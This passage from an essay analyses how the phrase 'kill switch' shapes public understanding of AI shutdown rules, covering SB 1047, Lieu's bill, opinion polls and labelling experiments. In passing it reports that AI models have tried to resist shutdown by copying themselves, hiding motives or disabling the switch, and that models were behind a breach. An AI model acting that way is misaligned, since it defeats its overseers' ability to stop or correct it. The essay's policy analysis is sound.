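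The phrase also raised a good question, because people who hear about a switch may ask where it is and whether it works on a downloaded copy. Open-source developers pressed that point against SB 1047 and won, though they might have objected just as strongly to the words "full shutdown". In Britain, Baroness Stowell had raised the problem in 2023 by asking about a product recall. "Recall" is arguably the better word, because it draws attention to the copies that customers already have.

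### The case that it misled

The phrase described a promise as if it were a device. Someone who saw only the headlines from Seoul could have concluded that 16 companies had agreed to install a kill switch, when they had agreed to stop under conditions they would set themselves. That impression would have made the public too confident. It benefited the companies, which got credit for a safeguard that nobody had to build, and perhaps the governments hosting the summit.

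People made a similar mistake about shutdown capabilities. When he introduced his bill in 2026, Ted Lieu said it was imperative that AI systems "have kill switches", according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. CalChamber's *'Godmother of AI' Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation* explained a kill switch as "a mechanism by which the program can be shut down at any time". Both descriptions suggest a component inside the model, but neither Lieu's bill nor SB 1047 required one. The idea of a built-in part reassured supporters, but it alarmed people who downloaded models because it suggested hidden code that a stranger could trigger. That alarm helped the opponents of SB 1047.

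"Kill switch" can also make a developer's duty to be able to shut down a model sound like a switch held by the government. SB 1047 gave state officials no such switch, so people who thought it did might have worried too much about state control, which again would have helped the bill's opponents. Others might have felt too safe because they believed an official was watching and ready to act.

The AI Kill Switch Act would give the government real power. *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), a news report on the website of Lieu's office, fairly described the aim as letting the government quickly order companies to turn off AI tools. But "kill switch" makes this power sound more direct than it is, since officials would have to wait for an incident and then rely on the company to carry out the order. The phrase is therefore likely to make the public too confident,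 which benefits the bill's sponsors because a switch sounds more decisive than an instruction.

The most serious misunderstanding is that a switch for "AI" seems to cover every copy of a model, including copies on strangers' computers that nobody controls. In 2024 this impression alarmed open-source developers and gave Li and Lofgren a vivid argument. It could also have falsely reassured everyone else about the copies that would be hardest to stop. That would have helped the bill's supporters in the short run, though some of them, including Mowshowitz, pointed out that the switch wouldn't cover those copies.

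The phrase can be used accurately. Brookings wrote that SB 1047 would require a "kill switch" for "all covered model instances under their control", meaning the developers' control. The words "under their control" prevent most of the confusion, but headlines rarely have room for them.

Finally, the phrase recalls science fiction. *Fortune* put "Terminator-style risks" in its headline about Seoul. Two years later, *Bipartisan Bill Seeks 'Kill Switch' for Frontier AI Models After Cyber Incident*, Yona's article for the legal website FindLaw, opened with the same films. Participants in the second round of the Engagious focus groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Terminator* and others. However, the groups' script had mentioned "science fiction" and "Hollywood", so the words "kill switch" may not have prompted these references.

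Films about AI could make people too confident in a shutdown or too frightened of AI, depending on which ones they remember. In *I, Robot*, destroying a central computer stops the robots' revolt, which fits the usual complaint that such films lead people to expect one switch to end the danger. In the *Terminator* story, though, trying to pull the plug provokes the machine into starting a nuclear war.

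The phrase's association with films gave campaigners a quick way to explain an unfamiliar danger, but it also made the danger easier for opponents to dismiss. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, reported that prominent people in the AI industry were calling the worries behind SB 1047 science fiction as they fought the bill.

Good reporting can correct the impression that a switch would solve the whole problem. Semafor put "kill switch" in quotation marks in its 2026 story and warned that models might resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. It added that people had already caught models trying all three.

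### Who used the phrase and who avoided it

In 2024, supporters of SB 1047 did not find the phrase useful. Wiener called it misleading in his July letter. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, quoted him calling the bill "a light touch, basic safety bill". Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a sponsor of the bill, told her that the group tried to focus on "super-reasonable issues". "Kill switch" would have undercut that message. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee used the phrase to assure open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain a kill switch.

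Opponents used the phrase much more freely. Li and Lofgren both attacked the clause under that name. CalChamber also applied it to data centres, complaining that their operators would have to implement a "kill switch" for emergencies. That was a reasonable name for the duty. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff had also used the phrase in April, without any apparent hostility.

Reporters did not use the phrase consistently. In May, *Fortune* announced a "kill switch" in its headline about Seoul. In July it published Goldman's long article on SB 1047, which mentioned neither the phrase nor the shutdown clause, and in August it ran Li's essay attacking the "kill switch." By 2026, some outlets had dropped the quotation marks, as in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

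Unlike Wiener, Lieu and Moran put the phrase in their bill's title. Timing was probably one reason. They introduced the bill two days after OpenAI acknowledged that its models were behind the Hugging Face breach, when a strong name was more likely to help than to sound excessive. The phrase also suited their purpose better than Wiener's, because Lieu was mainly worried about hosted models, which a company can turn off.

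### What the polls found

Both sides of the SB 1047 debate had polls to cite. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which co-sponsored the bill, commissioned one in May 2024, according to The American Prospect. David Binder Research's *California Likely Voter Survey* (2024) reports the results. Economic Security Project Action, another co-sponsor, commissioned a national poll from YouGov. It announced the poll in *New YouGov National Poll Shows 80% Support for SB 1047* (2024) and published the questions in its *Registered Voter Omnibus* (2024). The California Chamber of Commerce promoted a less favourable poll, which Rosenblatt (2024) reported in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*.

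The AI Policy Institute, a research group that favours regulation, ran several more polls, including its *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) in July. It and Dean Ball, who was sceptical of regulating AI, agreed on the wording of a September poll, which the institute published as *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*. In 2026 the institute asked about an "off switch", in a question described in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

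| Poll | Sample | What people read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | 800 likely California voters | Companies must test the most powerful systems and add reasonable safeguards | 77% | Not given |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | 1,000 Californians | Safety tests and liability for catastrophes, with arguments from both sides | 59% | 20% |
| The same poll, shutdown question | The same | Developers must be able to disable their own copies in an emergency | 73% | 6% |
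| Rosenblatt, August 2024 | 1,005 likely California voters | A new state agency, large fines for small startups, and companies leaving | 28% | 46% |
| Economic Security Project Action, September 2024 | 1,136 registered US voters | Almost the same as in May | 78% | 12% |
| AI Policy Institute with Ball, September 2024 | 1,018 likely California voters | Safety protocols, audits and a new state board, with arguments from both sides | 62% | 25% |
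| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | The most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% | 6% |

Support for SB 1047 in polls ranged from 28 to 78 percent, mostly because the pollsters described the bill so differently. Rosenblatt's question told people that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines. This was badly misleading, because the bill's cost thresholds excluded almost all small startups. Wiener called it a "push poll", one that tries to change opinions instead of measuring them, and told The American Prospect that it described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". A spokeswoman for the Chamber replied that the question came directly from the bill's language.

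The sponsors' question was also one-sided, though much closer to the bill's text. It mentioned biological weapons and attacks on the financial system but gave no argument against the bill. Economic Security Project Action's headline 80 percent figure came from a follow-up question on whether Newsom should sign or reject the bill, which had no option for people who were unsure.

The questions that gave both sides' arguments are more informative. Support on these was about 60 percent, including on the one Ball had helped write. The institute ran two further polls in August. AI Policy Institute's *Poll* reported 65 percent support early that month, and The American Prospect reported 70 percent near the end.

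None of the questions about the bill as a whole mentioned a shutdown, although the sponsors' question used the words "shutting down" about an attack on the power grid. These polls therefore can't show whether the "kill switch" argument helped or hurt SB 1047. They do suggest that many voters had no settled view of the bill, and a vivid label can influence such voters more easily.

The July shutdown question is the best evidence that the principle was popular without the phrase. The AI Policy Institute asked about "emergency shutdown capabilities" that would let developers disable copies "in their position" (presumably "possession"). Respondents supported this fairly dry and mostly accurate description of the duty by 73 percent to 6, though they heard no arguments against it, which probably raised support. Of the eight parts of the bill the institute tested separately, only a general requirement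 for safety measures did better, by one point.

The 86 percent figure from 2026 calls for more caution. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which gives the exact wording, respondents had to agree or disagree that there "should be a guaranteed 'off switch' for the most powerful AI systems". They had just read one statement that there was a serious risk of losing control of AI and another that companies should not build systems smarter than humans until they could control them, which made an off switch hard to oppose. In the same survey, other policies presented with arguments from both sides received between 55 and 71 percent support.

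The polls don't show how much the wording mattered. Support was 73 percent for "shutdown capabilities" and 86 percent for an "off switch". Opposition was 6 percent both times, while the share of people who were unsure fell from 20 percent to 9, as one might expect if a familiar phrase made the question easier. But the polls were two years apart, covered different populations and offered different answer options, and the news about AI had changed a great deal in between.

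Lieu's office overstated the poll when it announced that 86 percent of voters supported requiring "this exact kind" of guaranteed shutdown capability. The question hadn't mentioned companies, a law or the Department of Homeland Security. The AI Policy Institute itself noted that the question "did not specify a mechanism" and listed several possibilities, from controls on chips to cutting off a data centre's power. The word "guaranteed" is also a problem. The bill could not ensure that anyone would be able to stop a model whose weights were already public, so some of the 86 percent may have wanted more than Lieu was offering.

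A poll about a power closer to the one his bill would give the government also found support. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent of 1,690 American adults surveyed in June 2026 supported federal authority to block a risky AI system, while 89 percent wanted companies to disclose safety test results. However, "block" could mean preventing a release rather than shutting down a model that people already use.

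Together, the polls support Lieu's broader point that most voters want people to be able to stop dangerous AI. But the pollsters measured whether people approved of an off switch without testing whether they understood it. Someone could support one while wrongly believing that it would stop every copy of a model in the world, and none of these questions would have revealed the mistake.

### Experiments on labels and metaphors

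Researchers have tested whether other words change what people think of AI, with mixed results. The strongest evidence that labels matter comes from *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021). In its first experiment, 397 people each saw one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "computer program", and rated the thing it described. The term affected how complex people thought the thing was and how much they thought humans could control it.

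In a second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about a decision affecting a worker called Chris. The researchers changed only who or what made the decision, for example "an algorithm", "a robot" or a human manager. The term used for the system affected how people evaluated it, including how much they trusted it.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, found that describing AI in human-like terms made little or no difference to most of the opinions they measured, including fears of losing control of AI. They gave Americans seven or eight pages about either language models or the systems that recommend films and products. Half read versions with human-like descriptions, which said, for instance, that nobody fully understands how models "think". The rest read versions with plainer wording, such as "the mechanisms behind them".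 The researchers compared people's opinions before and after reading.

A separate group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophe. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. On safety testing, the data were about 37 times more likely if people's views had changed than if they hadn't, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. Even these articles had no clear effect on fears of losing control, which the researchers measured with statements such as one saying that humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI.

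The two studies may be compatible. Langer and colleagues' participants had little information besides the label, while Hou and colleagues' participants had several pages of facts. If that explains the different results, "kill switch" would mislead people who read only a headline more than people who read the whole article. Anyone who read past the headline of Sloan's *Fortune* article, for example, would have found the phrase explained. The conclusion about "kill switch" is only an inference, because both teams studied words for AI systems, not words for a safeguard, and neither measured the effect of hearing a phrase repeatedly for years.

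The Engagious focus groups also suggest that facts can matter more than labels. In the first round, the script cited warnings from the heads of AI companies, and conservatives were not convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe. In the second, the script described the Hugging Face breach instead, and participants found the danger much more plausible. This is weak evidence, because focus groups are small and the firm also changed other parts of the script. But it fits what happened in Congress, where Lieu and Moran relied on the breach as well as the phrase.

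*From tools to thieves* (2025) collected more than 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over 12 months and sorted them into 20 main types. The metaphors people chose gave clues to their existing attitudes, but a survey of this kind can't show whether a metaphor changed anyone's mind.

A fairly simple experiment could directly measure how much the phrase "kill switch" misleads people. Researchers could show one group a headline about a law requiring an AI "kill switch", and another group the same headline with "the ability to shut down models on their own computers" instead. They could ask both groups who would decide on a shutdown and whether the law would stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, then compare the number of wrong answers. Giving some participants the full article would show whether reading further corrects the mistake.
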